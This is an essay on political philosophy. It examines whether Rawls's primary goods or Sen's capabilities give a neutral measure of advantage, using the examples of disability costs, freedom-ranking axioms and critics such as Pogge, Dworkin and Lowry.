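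Rawls also holds that a bias would be unjust if, for example, only individualistic conceptions of the good could endure, or they became so dominant that religious and communal associations could not flourish, and the conditions that led to this were themselves unjust. Suppose a country's last monastery closes because it can find neither novices nor affordable land. On Rawls's view, this is something to lament, but not an injustice if the markets, taxes and schools that caused it were just. Even a society in which only individualists remained would pass his test if it had come about justly. Critics may say that such a society leaves too little space for other ways of life. Rawls answers that we can judge how much space is sufficient only by using a reasonable conception of justice.

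In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls also denies that his theory treats everything beyond useful means as a matter of individual choice, which would bias it arbitrarily towards individualism. He points to the political virtues and to the good of a well-ordered society, which citizens achieve together. This reply defends the theory better than it defends the metric. Ruth could not have a larger share than Tomas of the good of living in a well-ordered society, so that good plays no part in deciding which of them is better off.

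Rawls's position is reasonable as an account of what citizens owe one another, because no government could compensate every way of life that loses followers. But the last monk has still lost something, even though nobody treated him unjustly.

### A citizen who can change her mind

From 1982, Rawls based his list on the ideal of a citizen who can revise her conception of the good. The political philosopher Michael Sandel doubts that this ideal is as undemanding as Rawls makes it sound. In a review of *Political Liberalism*, Sandel (1994) traces it to the claim in *A Theory of Justice* that the self is prior to its ends. Rawls later restricted this claim to politics, so that people are to regard themselves as independent of any particular ends only in their role as citizens.

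Sandel replies that this still asks a great deal of a believer. In politics, her claim that God commands a day of rest has the same standing as a neighbour's wish to sleep late. Both count only because citizens put them forward, regardless of the moral importance of their ends.

Rawls thinks that modern democracies already separate people's identity as citizens from their other commitments, because their members disagree so much about religion and morals. Sandel questions whether an idea is justified just because it is present in a political culture. Stephen Douglas, the senator who debated Abraham Lincoln in 1858, wanted the national government to take no position on the morality of slavery, since Americans disagreed about it. Sandel asks how political liberalism can reject Douglas's position and oppose slavery without presupposing some comprehensive moral view. Rawls can reply that the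 freedom and equality of citizens is a moral idea, though one limited to politics. If so, he is offering the believer a moral position that she may reject, rather than a neutral one.

The position also affects how the index ranks people. Imagine two women who take the same religious vows in different countries. The first may leave her order whenever she likes, while the law holds the second to her vow for life. Other things equal, Rawls's index ranks the first woman higher because she has a liberty that the second lacks. The second might disagree, because she wanted to make a promise that she could not take back, and she could not have made one in the first woman's country. A greater liberty would be a loss for someone with her convictions, contrary to what Rawls said in 1971.

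There are excellent reasons not to enforce such vows, since people make them young and under pressure from their families, and some come to regret them bitterly. But refusing to enforce them protects the woman who may change her mind at the expense of the one who wants others to hold her to her word. The ideal of a citizen who can revise her aims is therefore not neutral between them, and the dispute in such a case is partly about what is good for a person, as well as about how citizens should treat one another.

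### The fault that capabilities inherited

Sen and Nussbaum both consider their work compatible with Rawls's political liberalism. According to *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?*, Sen thinks capabilities are best incorporated within primary goods. Nussbaum would make hers part of an overlapping consensus, an agreement on political principles among people who support them for different reasons.

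In *From Primary Goods to Capabilities*, the political theorist Eric Nelson (2008) argues that the capability approach fails the requirement of neutrality that Sen and Nussbaum both endorse. He examines the claim that capabilities are neutral because, like primary goods, they are things it is rational to want whatever else one wants. He traces this failure of neutrality to the approach's origins in Rawls, and argues that it raises serious doubts about whether Rawls's own account of primary goods is coherent.

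The monk's case suggests how both theories could have this kind of fault. Suppose the state offers everyone, instead of an extra 10,000, a real opportunity to take part in politics. Nobody has to use the opportunity, just as nobody has to keep the money, but it can still burden people who don't use it, because it requires schools, public meetings and a culture in which people expect one another to have opinions. Someone who thinks it best to leave government to God's appointed rulers need not vote, but still has to live in that culture.

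This reasoning is most damaging to Rawls's 1971 argument, which depended on primary goods being useful to everyone. It does less harm to his 1982 version, which openly relies on an ideal of citizenship. The more accurate complaint about that version is that it is partial, which Rawls never really denied. A defender of capabilities could likewise say that citizens need capabilities, whether or not everyone wants them.

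Lehning saw Sen's approach as more neutral than primary goods, but Lowry's *Beyond Equality of What* argues that liberals cannot adequately answer Sen's criticism of primary goods within a conventional neutralist framework. In later work Lowry defends "public value perfectionism", a limited form of the view that institutions may promote some ways of life because they are better, and argues that at least one familiar kind of liberal neutrality requires it. Lowry is thus willing to change what neutrality means to make room for Sen's criticism. If Nelson is right, those who reject capabilities as partial cannot return to primary goods as the neutral alternative. They would have to argue that the side Rawls takes is easier for people to accept.

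## Sen's objection that the same goods do different things for different people

Primary goods served the monk and the socialist badly because their ends were unusual, but Sen's objection applies even to people with ordinary ends. Two people may want the same things from life and have the same rights and income, yet one may be able to do much less with those goods because of her body or her surroundings.

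### The man whom no metric helps

In *Equality of What?*, Sen uses his example of the disabled man against primary goods as well as utility. Rawls's difference principle gives the man "neither more nor less" on account of his disability. If he has the same liberties, opportunities and income as his neighbours, his index of primary goods is the same as theirs.

Sen argues that combining the two metrics would still leave some needs uncounted. A combined metric could support a claim to help from someone who has a full share of primary goods but low utility. But the cheerful version of the man lacks neither, so no weighting of the two gives a reason to help him get about. Sen concludes that both metrics leave out something that matters.

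The argument works only for readers who agree that the cheerful man still has a claim to help. A utilitarian could reply that a contented man needs nothing more. That reply is consistent, but it makes a person's claim to a wheelchair depend on how unhappy they are.

Rawls warned in 1975 that hard cases can "distract our moral perception" by making us think of people distant from us, whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Sen grants that this can happen, but replies that leaving disabilities out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also argues that the problem extends beyond a few hard cases, because people's needs vary with their health, the climate, their working conditions and even their size, since a large man needs more food and cloth than a small one.

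### Goods and what they do

Sen finds an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's theory because it treats goods as advantage itself, rather than treating advantage as a relation between goods and the person who has them. Utility is at least a relation of this kind, but it concerns only the person's mental reaction. Sen wants to measure something between the goods and the mental reaction.

He later explained this with a bicycle. A bicycle is a good, and one of its characteristics is providing transport. It enables its owner to get around, and she may enjoy the ride. An index of primary goods counts the bicycle, or the money that would buy it, and a utilitarian counts the enjoyment. Sen counts the ability to get around, which a bicycle does not give to someone who cannot use her legs. In the lecture he called such abilities "basic capabilities". His other examples were meeting one's nutritional needs,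 having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the social life of the community. He presented the idea as an extension of Rawls's approach, since Rawls too valued goods for what people could do with them.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge, who studied under Rawls, denies in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* that Rawls was confused in the way "fetishism" suggests. He imagines two workers who do identical work for the same wage. Both want money only for what they can do with it, but one is worse at turning it into the things she wants to do. We may still think it unfair to tax her less for that reason. People can value goods purely as means and also believe that justice concerns how those means are shared. Pointing out that equal goods leave people with unequal abilities describes this view but does not refute it.

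This is a good defence of Rawls against the charge of confusion, but it is less persuasive as a defence of his metric. The example concerns fair treatment of two people who have done the same work, whereas the metric is supposed to identify the least advantaged. We can agree that the two workers should pay the same tax and still think that one of them is worse off.

### Functionings, capabilities and conversion factors

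Sen later developed basic capabilities into a more general vocabulary. A **functioning** is something a person does or is, such as cycling to work or being well nourished. A **capability** is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has the legal right to vote and nobody would stop her, but the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away. If she has no way to get there, she is formally free to vote but lacks the capability. A person's **capability set** contains all the combinations of functionings she can choose from. Combinations matter because Tomas may be able to work full time or look after his father, but not both.

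Sen often contrasts fasting with starving. A monk fasting for Lent may eat as little as a man who cannot afford food, and be just as undernourished. A measure of functionings would rank them equally on nutrition, but a measure of capabilities would rank the monk higher because he could eat if he chose to. An official who used the capability measure would have no reason to interfere with the monk's fast.

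Pogge points out that Rawls, like Sen, counts what people have access to, whether or not they take it, so it is a mistake to say that Sen measures freedom and Rawls measures outcomes. Rawls's index does not rank a man lower for turning down an income he could have. Sen and Rawls disagree about whether to measure people's access to goods or their access to functionings.

A **conversion factor** is a feature of a person or setting that determines how much functioning a resource yields. All three kinds can affect what a bicycle does for its owner. Her strength and balance are personal factors. The roads are an environmental factor, since a bicycle is of little use on deep sand. If her neighbours harass women who cycle alone, that is a social factor. Lowry, in *Sen’s Capability Critique*, applies the same division to a wheelchair user. She has to pay for the chair, many buildings have steps,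 and other people's attitudes keep her out of some activities.

Sen put these ideas into symbols in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). The symbols are easier to follow without the subscripts he used to mark each person.

- *x* is the bundle of goods that a person has.
- *c(x)* is the characteristics of those goods, such as the transport a bicycle provides or the calories in bread. They are the same whoever owns the goods.
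- *f* is one way in which the person can use those characteristics, and *F* is the set of all the ways open to her.
- *b = f(c(x))* is the combination of functionings she achieves.

If *X* is the set of bundles she could obtain, her capability set *Q* contains every *b* she could reach by choosing some *x* from *X* and some *f* from *F*. Sen treats happiness as a further function of *b*, so two people may be equally happy even though one can do much less. *F* differs from person to person, whereas the personal term *p* in Rawls's formula was the same for every citizen.

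### Two people with 400 a week

In an invented example, Nadia and Colin each have 400 a week after tax. Rent, food and ordinary bills cost each of them 280, which leaves 120. Nadia uses a wheelchair. Maintaining it, heating her flat for longer and paying someone to help with the housework cost her another 70, so she has 50 left. Both of them like to spend evenings in town. Colin pays 4 for a return trip by bus. The buses have steps, so Nadia has to pay 20 for a taxi.

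If Colin goes out five times in a week, he still has 100 for other things, while Nadia cannot afford to go out three times. Let *t* be the number of evenings out and *m* the money left over. Colin can choose any combination in which *4t + m* is at most 120, and Nadia can choose any in which *20t + m* is at most 50. Every combination open to her is open to him, and he has many others, so we can tell that her capability set is smaller without deciding how much an evening out is worth.

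Suppose the government now raises Nadia's income to 410. If she and Colin have equal shares of the other primary goods, Rawls's index ranks her above him. Colin can still do everything she can do, and more, so almost any conception of the good that gives weight to evenings out or spending money would rank him higher. The index therefore fails the test of neutrality of ranking. This objection requires only that Nadia want what Colin wants, whereas the doubts raised by the monk's case depended on his unusual view of money.

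Nadia would need 550 a week, 150 more than she started with, to have five evenings out and 100 left over, as Colin does. If the buses had ramps, she could take them for 4 a trip and would need only 70 more than she started with. A government could therefore make up for much of her disadvantage by adding ramps, without giving her any money, but a measure based only on her income would not show the improvement.

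### Estimating the extra cost

Economists have tried to measure how much further the same income goes for some households than for others. Doorley, Kakoulidou and Simon (2025), in *Adjusting Estimates of Poverty for the Cost of Disability*, used a 2022 survey that asked 4,660 Irish households whether they could afford such things as a warm home, replacements for worn-out furniture, and a drink or a meal with friends once a month. They sorted the households into three levels by how many of these things they went without. They then estimated how a household's level depended on its income and on whether any member was disabled, allowing for other differences between households.

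Doorley and colleagues used these two effects to calculate how much extra income would make up for a disability. In their model, having a disabled member lowered a household's score by 0.805, while each unit of income, on a logarithmic scale, raised it by 1.369. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.59, so they put the cost of disability at 59 per cent of these households' disposable income, or about €555 a week on average. The estimate was 52 per cent when they instead asked how hard people found it to make ends meet. For households where a member had severe limitations, the first measure gave 93 per cent. After they deducted the extra costs from income, the share of disabled people at risk of poverty rose from 24 per cent to between 65 and 75 per cent.

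These effects are very large, but the same researchers got a far smaller one with a second method. Using household spending diaries from 2015 and 2016, they estimated that a disabled adult needs only 9 per cent more than another adult. One reason for the difference is that spending records do not show what people go without. If Nadia stays at home because she cannot afford a taxi, she spends nothing on taxis. The diaries also seem to have missed many disabled people, who made up 6 per cent of adults in that survey and 18 per cent in the later one.

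In their *Opening Statement to Joint Committee on Social Protection, Rural and Community Development* (2025), Doorley and Simon told Irish legislators that they put more weight on the first method because it captures unmet need. They also warned that people may overstate or understate their disabilities and what they can afford. A household's savings may affect the result too, since people who have been poor for years will find it harder to replace a sofa than people who have the same income but more savings.

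Researchers using the first method have found large costs elsewhere. *The extra costs of disability in Chile* (2026) puts them at 46 per cent of disposable income. In Britain, *Disability Price Tag 2025* (2025), by the disability charity Scope, estimates that disabled households need an extra £1,095 a month to have the same standard of living as other households.

To measure how far an income goes, researchers must decide what people should be able to do with it. The Irish list includes a car, a week's holiday away from home and a weekly roast or its equivalent. Most Irish households probably want these things, but the monk does not, and a list of what he wants would have produced a different figure. The estimates are good evidence that equal incomes do not buy disabled and non-disabled people the same standard of living, but their measure of the difference is not neutral about how to live.

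### Rawls's replies

Rawls never denied that someone like Nadia may need more than other people. He set such cases aside by assuming that every citizen's physical needs and psychological capacities fall within a normal range. He wanted to work out fair terms among people who could all cooperate over a complete life, and to deal with harder cases afterwards. In his 1982 essay he suggested leaving special health needs to legislators, who, unlike the people in the original position, would know how common various illnesses and disabilities were and how much treatment would cost.

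It makes sense to leave the size of a hospital budget to legislators, but Rawls's assumption about the normal range helps to determine the metric before they start work. If they use his index, they will find that Nadia is no worse off than Colin, and they will need some other reason to spend more on her. Disability is also too common to treat as a late correction. According to Doorley and colleagues, the Irish census of 2022 found that 22 per cent of the population had a long-lasting condition or difficulty of some degree.

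Rawls also conceded in 1982 that Sen's idea might be an essential complement to the use of primary goods. If it is, primary goods alone are not an adequate measure of advantage, at least in a society that includes disabled people.

Rawls gave a fuller reply in section 51 of *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). He argues that he had not ignored capabilities, because he chose the primary goods by asking what citizens need to develop and use their two moral powers. He also argues that the index is flexible, because it measures what people can expect over a complete life, which can include services as well as cash. Suppose everyone has the same guarantee of medical treatment. Colin stays healthy, while Nadia has an accident and receives treatment worth 50,000. On Rawls's account they have equal shares of this good, because each could count on the same care.

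This works well for a broken leg, where the aim is to restore someone to an ordinary working life. It is less clear what the guarantee should offer a person with an incurable condition who needs taxis and help at home every week. Rawls could extend the guarantee to cover those needs, but legislators would then have to decide how much mobility it should secure, and to that extent they would be measuring capabilities.

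Lowry shows how far Rawls could go in this direction. Rawls's principles already require governments to look at how people fare in education, work and politics, and to act if their wealth or race, for example, is holding them back. A Rawlsian government could therefore object to steps at the entrance to an office or a polling station. But Rawls measures people's opportunities in private and social life by their income and wealth, because he does not want the state to judge which leisure activities are valuable. Lowry gives the example of a person who can walk but not run. A Rawlsian government would probably not pay for a treatment that would enable her to run, since nobody needs to run to study, work or vote. It could put ramps on the bus that takes Nadia to work, but would have no such reason if she used it only for evenings out.

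Pogge defends Rawls's kind of metric but thinks that Rawls's method supports Sen. The people in the original position want to be able to pursue their conceptions of the good, whatever these turn out to be, and a person in poor health is less able to do so. They would therefore want those with less natural good fortune to receive more resources. Pogge resists this conclusion only because he rejects the original position as a way of choosing principles. Rawls cannot reject it, so he has to assume that everyone is within the normal range.

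### Pogge's defence of resources

Pogge argues that Sen makes capabilities look better than they are by comparing them with a crude measure of income. A more careful measure of resources could take account of much of what concerns Sen. A job selling fast food in Alaska for $910 a month is worse than the same job in San Diego for $900, because a worker in Alaska has to buy a heavy coat and pay more for heating. We can subtract these costs as we would the cost of a uniform. A pregnant woman needs more food because two people have to live on it.

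Pogge deals with many disabilities by asking whether society treats people equally. If a town's traffic signals are visible but make no sound, the town is treating blind people worse than others, and it could make up for this by giving them guide dogs. The same reasoning would give Nadia a claim to ramps on the buses or to the extra 80 a week she would otherwise spend on taxis. Pogge also thinks society owes compensation to people whose disabilities it helped cause, for instance through childhood malnutrition or road accidents. But if Nadia was born with her condition and society played no part in causing it, then on his view she has no claim of justice to the remaining 70, though her fellow citizens may have a duty of humanity to help.

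The cause of a disability may well affect who ought to pay for it. Pogge quotes Sen himself as saying that a theory of justice cannot ignore the difference between an injury that others inflict and an internal illness. But the cause does not affect how badly off Nadia is, since her bills are the same either way. So Pogge's distinction is relevant to the distributive rule but does little to show which metric is best.

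His example of the traffic signals also seems to depend on capabilities. Blind people have the same right to use the crossing, and the same lights, as everyone else. We can tell that the town is treating them worse only because we know they cannot cross safely. The same is true of Nadia and the bus, which she has every right to board.

Pogge has a more troubling objection. He argues that anyone who wants to compensate people for their bodies or minds must be prepared to say publicly that some people are worse endowed than others overall. Nadia cannot just point to one respect in which she is worse off, because the people who would pay may have difficulties of their own. We have no agreed scale for weighing good health against good looks, or acne against melancholy, and Pogge thinks we are better off without one because we can then see human differences as variety rather than a hierarchy.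 He imagines officials sending out letters that begin "Dear Naturally Disfavored". Many disability groups reject such labels, and some Deaf couples have asked for help in conceiving Deaf children.

The letter would be insulting, but a capability metric does not require anyone to send it. Nadia's claim is that she cannot get into town, and it is no weaker if she is the best mathematician on her street and happier than Colin. She can also say that the problem is the steps on the bus, not her legs. Pogge's own remedies also require officials to find out who is disabled, since they cannot give guide dogs to blind people without knowing who is blind.

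The objection still has some force. A man who is too shy to speak to strangers may also spend his evenings at home, and he can ask why the council pays for taxis but not for lessons in conversation. To avoid ranking Nadia and the shy man as people, officials must decide which functionings matter and how much of each a person should be able to achieve. That is a judgement about what is good for people, which Rawls had hoped to avoid by counting goods.

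### Plans that suit typical bodies

The case for primary goods can be neutral in justification and still produce a metric that favours some plans of life over others. Its defenders do not claim that able-bodied people lead better lives. But with equal goods, Nadia will find it easier to carry out plans that make few demands on her body or on public transport. A life devoted to correspondence chess would cost her little more than it would cost Colin, while a life of hill farming would cost her far more. She may gradually give up plans that suit a typical body because they are expensive for her.

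Rawls's reply to the wine drinker does not apply to Nadia, who has no expensive tastes. Almost anything she might want to do outside her home costs her more, and Rawls assumed that nobody was in her position when he decided what a fair share would be. The problem also arises for people who want little. A monk who uses a wheelchair may want no more money than the other monks do, but he cannot pray with them if the chapel is at the top of a staircase.

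Lowry proposes a compromise that would keep most of Rawls's theory. Governments would still use income and wealth to measure people's opportunities in private life, but they would also draw up a public list of leisure and social activities from which disability should not exclude anyone. Citizens would not have to agree that an activity was worth encouraging. Someone could support public funding for sit-skis, which let people ski sitting down, and still oppose subsidies for skiing in general.

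This would commit the state to fewer judgements about how to live than a general ranking of activities would. But Lowry accepts that it is a constrained form of perfectionism, because someone has to decide what goes on the list. The people who draw it up will probably think of skiing before bell-ringing, and sit-skis would not help Nadia climb the tower if she wanted to ring the bells in her parish church.

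## Whether freedom can be measured without judging what it is for

Officials who draw up a list like Lowry's have to say which activities matter. They could avoid this if they measured only how much each person is able to do and let her decide what was worth doing. Such a metric would favour neither skiers nor bell-ringers. Sen often describes capabilities as freedoms, so it also seems natural to read him as proposing this kind of metric.

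### Harmful and trivial options

Some writers use a value-laden definition of "capability" that covers only opportunities worth having. On the value-neutral definition, a capability is the freedom to do or be anything, including things that are harmful or pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the case for the neutral definition. Someone studying domestic violence may need to ask whether husbands have the capability to beat their wives, and could not ask this if capabilities were good by definition. The value of an opportunity can also change with circumstances. Caring for a child may be a joy, or a burden that social pressure puts on women. A choice between two equally good washing liquids is trivial, but it matters if one turns out to affect people's health.

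The neutral definition is more useful for research, but it doesn't tell an official how to rank people. If the police start arresting violent husbands, those men can do less than before, yet few people would say they are owed compensation. The encyclopedia accepts that a theory with a particular purpose will probably need criteria for selecting capabilities. An official who adopts the neutral definition therefore still has to judge which options matter, unless she can compare whole capability sets by something like their size.

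### Counting the options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived the consequences of that idea. In their model, there are finitely many options, and a person may choose one from the set available. *A ≿ B* means that set *A* offers at least as much freedom as set *B*, *A ≻ B* that it offers more, and *A ~ B* that they offer the same. They require the ranking to satisfy three axioms.

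1. **Indifference between no-choice situations:** *{x} ~ {y}*. Someone who can only take the bus has no choice, and neither has someone who can only take a taxi, so they are equally free.
2. **Strict monotonicity:** *{x, y} ≻ {x}* when *x* and *y* are different. Having two options gives more freedom than having just one of them.
3. **Independence:** if *x* is in neither *A* nor *B*, then *A ≿ B* exactly when *A ∪ {x} ≿ B ∪ {x}*, where *∪* means "together with". Adding the same new option to both sets does not change how they compare.

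If the ranking is also transitive (when *A ≿ B* and *B ≿ C*, then *A ≿ C*), the only rule that satisfies all three axioms is that a set with more options offers more freedom, and sets with the same number of options offer equal freedom.

To see why, compare *{a, b}* with *{c, d}*. The first axiom gives *{a} ~ {c}*, and independence lets us add *b* to both, so *{a, b} ~ {c, b}*. Similarly, *{b} ~ {d}*, and adding *c* to both gives *{c, b} ~ {c, d}*, so *{a, b} ~ {c, d}*. Replacing options one at a time in this way can turn any set into any other of the same size, so all sets of the same size offer equal freedom. Strict monotonicity gives *{a, b} ≻ {a}*, and adding *c* to both gives *{a, b, c} ≻ {a, c}*. Any extra option therefore adds freedom, and a larger set must outrank every smaller one.

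Suppose that on Sunday Ruth can go to church, visit her grandchildren or stay at home. A prisoner must spend the day in the laundry, where he can wash his shirt with any of four brands of powder. Under the counting rule, he is freer than Ruth because he has four options and she has three. Treating the four brands as one option requires a judgement that the difference between two powders does not matter and the difference between church and grandchildren does. Without such judgements, we could also count each pew Ruth might sit in as a separate option, which could make her freer than the prisoner.

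Pattanaik and Xu called the rule "naive" and suspected that the independence axiom was at fault. By the first axiom, a person who can travel only by train is as free as one who can travel only in a blue car. If both can also use a red car, independence implies that they are still equally free, although one can choose between a train and a car and the other only between two colours of car. The obvious fix is to give less weight to options that resemble each other. But a member of a church that permits only plain black cars would not consider colour a minor difference, so a measure of resemblance may also favour some conceptions of the good.

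Counting works better when the options are already fixed and much alike, as when a housing office allots flats. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, study allocation procedures in which nobody can gain by misstating her preferences. They treat a person's freedom as the set of outcomes she could obtain by stating different preferences, and compare these sets either by size or by whether one contains the other. Containment is less arbitrary than size, but if one person may choose any flat and the others must take what they are given, no other procedure can give anyone more freedom without taking options away from the person who chooses. Basteck and Lojkine therefore also want a way to compare one person's freedom with another's.

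### Valuing the options

Sen rejected the counting rule because it ignores what the options are like. In his essay "Capability and Well-Being" (1993), he finds it odd to say that someone who must choose among three options she considers bad, awful and gruesome is as free as someone whose three options are, in her view, good, excellent and superb. In another of his examples, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, ridding a district of malaria increases people's capability but does not give them more options, since they lose the option of living in a malarial area. Sen concluded that nobody can rank sets of options by freedom without considering the value of the options.

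*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010) considers several answers to the question of whose values the ranking should use. Economists usually judge a set of options by the one the person likes best. By that standard, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer is equally free whether that is the only career open to her or one of dozens, because careers she would not choose don't count.

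Foster also describes a way to rank sets of options for someone who may have any of several preference orderings when they choose. One set ranks at least as high as another if, by every ordering, its best option is at least as good as the other's best. If the orderings belong to people with different reasonable conceptions of the good, this is very close to neutrality of ranking. But the more orderings we admit, the fewer comparisons we can make. If we admit every possible ordering, one set ranks above another only if it contains everything in the other and something more.

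Colin passes that test against Nadia, since he can afford every combination of evenings out and spending money that she can. Suppose the theatre reserves a front-row space for wheelchair users. Nadia has an option that Colin lacks, and someone could conceivably care more about sitting in the front row than about anything else. The strictest version of the method cannot rank Colin above her, although he can go out far more often. To restore the ranking, an official would have to dismiss that preference as unreasonable, or at least assume that nobody has it.

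### Carter's defence of measuring freedom alone

The political philosopher Ian Carter thinks Sen gave up too soon. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he argues that if we measure freedom by the value of options, calling for more freedom adds nothing to calling for valuable options. He thinks freedom also has "non-specific value", which does not depend on the value of the particular things a person is free to do. People do not know what they will want in ten years or what they might discover by experiment, and they need some range of action to be in charge of their lives. Money is similarly useful to someone who has not yet decided what to buy.

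Carter proposes measuring the physical extent, in space and time, of the actions open to a person, rather than counting options by name. This handles the laundry example well, because four ways of tipping powder into a machine take up hardly more space than one, while Ruth's option of travelling across town takes up much more.

But physical extent is a poor guide to what people care about. Suppose a government forbids a short spoken prayer and opens a new ring road. The prayer takes a few seconds and the road gives drivers many more miles to travel, so people's overall freedom may have increased by Carter's measure. He can accept this, because he allows that a particular freedom may be precious even if it is a small part of someone's overall freedom. His reasons for the measure do not assume that any way of life is better than another, so the measure has neutrality of justification. As a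 metric of advantage, though, it would rank believers as better off after losing their prayer, and so fail on neutrality of ranking. His argument supports counting the extent of freedom among the things that matter, but not using it alone to decide who is better off.

### "Reason to value"

Sen often describes capability as the freedom to live a life that one has "reason to value". The phrase lets him exclude harmful and trivial options, but its meaning determines how neutral the resulting metric is.

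"Reason to value" could mean that a person has reason to value whatever she has thought about and judged valuable. The monk's poverty would then qualify, as would the farming parents' wish to end their children's schooling at fourteen, provided that they have thought about it. An official could justify the metric neutrally, without judging anyone's creed, and each person's own judgments would determine how her options rank. But Ruth has thought about choir practice and decided that she doesn't miss it, so her lost hearing would count for less. Each person would also have a different list of valuable options, so the official couldn't use the lists to compare Ruth with Tomas unless they overlapped.

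Alternatively, a person may have reason to value what she would value after proper reflection or public discussion. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, finds something like this in Sen's later work. Sen worries that people adapt to deprivation and that they see the world from one position, as when the sun and the moon look the same size from the earth. He thinks discussion with people in other positions can correct both errors, which is partly why he wants the public, rather than a theorist with a fixed list, to decide which capabilities matter.

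Jansson argues that this procedure already favours an ideal of life in which people examine their values and direct themselves, and that it rules out other ways of deciding what to value, such as trusting a religious text or one's grandmother. Sen might answer that autonomy requires only that people endorse their own desires on reflection, whatever those desires are. Jansson replies that this test could be passed by the prisoner in the film *Life of Brian* who is being tortured by the Romans but thinks they are great and that he deserves it. To explain what is wrong with the prisoner's preference, Sen would have to say what conditions allow people to form values of their own, and that is a view about what is good for them. Jansson does not object to this view, and thinks Sen could admit to it without making his approach less attractive.

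The argument is stronger against Sen's treatment of adaptation than against his treatment of ordinary mistakes. If a farming mother keeps her son at home because she wrongly believes that the school is full of tuberculosis, a neighbour can correct her by appealing to what she already cares about. But she might instead keep him at home because the elders say that God wishes it. An official who discounts this reason because she has never questioned the elders is treating an examined life as better than a trusting one, so his case for the metric is no longer neutral. If the state promotes such questioning to improve public discussion, deference will also become harder to pass on, which reduces neutrality of effect.

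Finally, people may have reason to value whatever is objectively valuable, even if no discussion would persuade them. This reading handles Ruth's case easily, since an official can say that conversation is good and that she has lost much of it. But it explicitly abandons neutrality of justification. Its rankings will also conflict with any reasonable conception of the good that values things differently, such as a hermit's view that conversation is a distraction. The official can still let people live as they like, but this toleration does not make the metric neutral.

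### Whether capabilities presuppose a single doctrine

Rawls made the more general charge in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* that Sen's objection to primary goods relied on a comprehensive doctrine, which a political conception of justice should avoid. The charge is understandable, because we apparently need to know how much each functioning matters before we can say that one person can do less than another overall, and religions and philosophies disagree about how much each matters.

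Sen answered in "Justice: Means versus Freedoms" (1990) that a disabled person may get less out of primary goods whatever doctrine she holds. Kwarciński (2006) recounts his example in *Możliwości czy dobra pierwotne?* ("Capabilities or primary goods?"). Two people have the same primary goods but disagree about two ends, *A* and *B*. From best to worst, the first ranks the possible results *2A, 2B, A, B*, and the second ranks them *2B, 2A, B, A*. The first can achieve any of the four, but the second has a disability and can achieve only *A* or *B*. By the first person's ordering, the best available result is *2A* for the first person and *A* for the second. By the second person's ordering, it is *2B* for the first person and *B* for the second. Both orderings therefore rank the disabled person's opportunities lower, despite the disagreement about ends.

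Kwarciński concludes that Rawls's charge fails, because Sen's criticism concerns differences between people's abilities and is compatible with any number of ends. That is clearly right for this example, but the example works because everything open to the second person is also open to the first. Suppose instead that the first can achieve *2A* or *B*, and the second *A* or *2B*. Each then has the better opportunities by their own ordering. We cannot tell from their capabilities which of them is worse off unless we decide how much *A* and *B* matter. Sen has shown that some comparisons of capability need no comprehensive doctrine, which answers Rawls's charge in its general form. But Rawls's worry remains reasonable wherever each person can do something that the other cannot.

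### Dworkin's dilemma

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted that capability was a separate metric. In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), he argues that Sen's proposal can mean one of two things. If it means that people should be equally able to achieve happiness, self-respect and similar goals, it is a version of equality of welfare, and has the difficulties of measuring advantage by how satisfied or successful people are. If it means that people should have equal means, including physical and mental powers, to pursue their goals, it is the equality of resources that Dworkin himself defends.

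Dworkin counts health and strength as personal resources. To decide what society owes Nadia, he would ask how much insurance against a disability like hers people would buy if they had equal money and an equal risk of having it. People's own preferences would then determine the payment, and the metric would stay neutral because no official would have to rank activities.

The first half of the dilemma is easy to answer, because a metric of what people are able to do measures something other than their welfare. Nadia may be as happy as Colin, and as successful in the aims she has settled for, but unable to afford a third evening in town. The fasting monk may be hungry yet have the capability to eat.

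The second half is harder because Dworkin's idea of resources covers much of what Sen wanted to include. But the cyclist whose neighbours harass women riding alone may have a bicycle, strong legs and a good road, so she lacks none of the usual resources. Roland Pierik and Ingrid Robeyns, in *Resources versus Capabilities* (2007), argue that Dworkin's theory neglects disadvantages that come from such social norms. Dworkin could call the harassment an injustice and ask the police to stop it. But if he wants the metric to show that she is worse off in the meantime, he has to look at what she is able to do.

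The insurance test is not perfectly neutral either. Most people would insure against being unable to get to work or the shops, but few would pay extra to cover being unable to climb a church tower. A payment based on the average policy would therefore suit Nadia better if she had typical plans than if she wanted to ring bells.

### Lowry's case that neutral tools are not enough

Lowry argues that neutralists cannot meet Sen's criticism without giving up part of their neutrality. Officials can probably rank political and economic opportunities by neutral standards, but they would have trouble doing the same for what Lowry calls civil opportunities, which are chances to take part in social and cultural life. Simply counting these opportunities would not help, because one beneficial opportunity is worth more than two harmful ones.

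Lowry tests a more promising neutral method. People excluded from social life also tend to have a weaker voice in politics and a harder time at work, so a council might value an activity by its importance for inclusion, and judge that importance by how many people take part. Being unable to eat at McDonald's would then matter more than being unable to eat at Charlie Trotter's, an expensive restaurant, regardless of which had better food. But sitting in traffic jams is also common, and people who avoid them don't feel excluded. Lowry thinks the method reverses cause and effect, since the activities that matter for inclusion are common because people value them. The method also works badly for minorities. A deaf person may need to feel at home among other deaf people as well as in the wider town, and the activities that hold a small group together are often ones few outsiders share.

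A neutralist could reply that the council should ask people what they value and record the answers without endorsing them. Lowry comes close to allowing this by suggesting that activities matter for inclusion because people widely *believe* they contribute to well-being. A neutral official can report what people believe. But a survey of the whole town would still overlook the bell-ringers, and separate surveys of each group would produce more requests than the council could pay for. Settling the matter by majority vote would disadvantage minorities, so a council that wanted to treat them fairly would have to consider how much each activity mattered.

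Lowry's public list therefore needs some perfectionism, but citizens would only have to ask which activities are so important that losing access to them through an impairment would seriously damage a person's inclusion or equal standing. Someone who sees little point in worship could still agree that the chance to worship belongs on the list because worship is important to other people.

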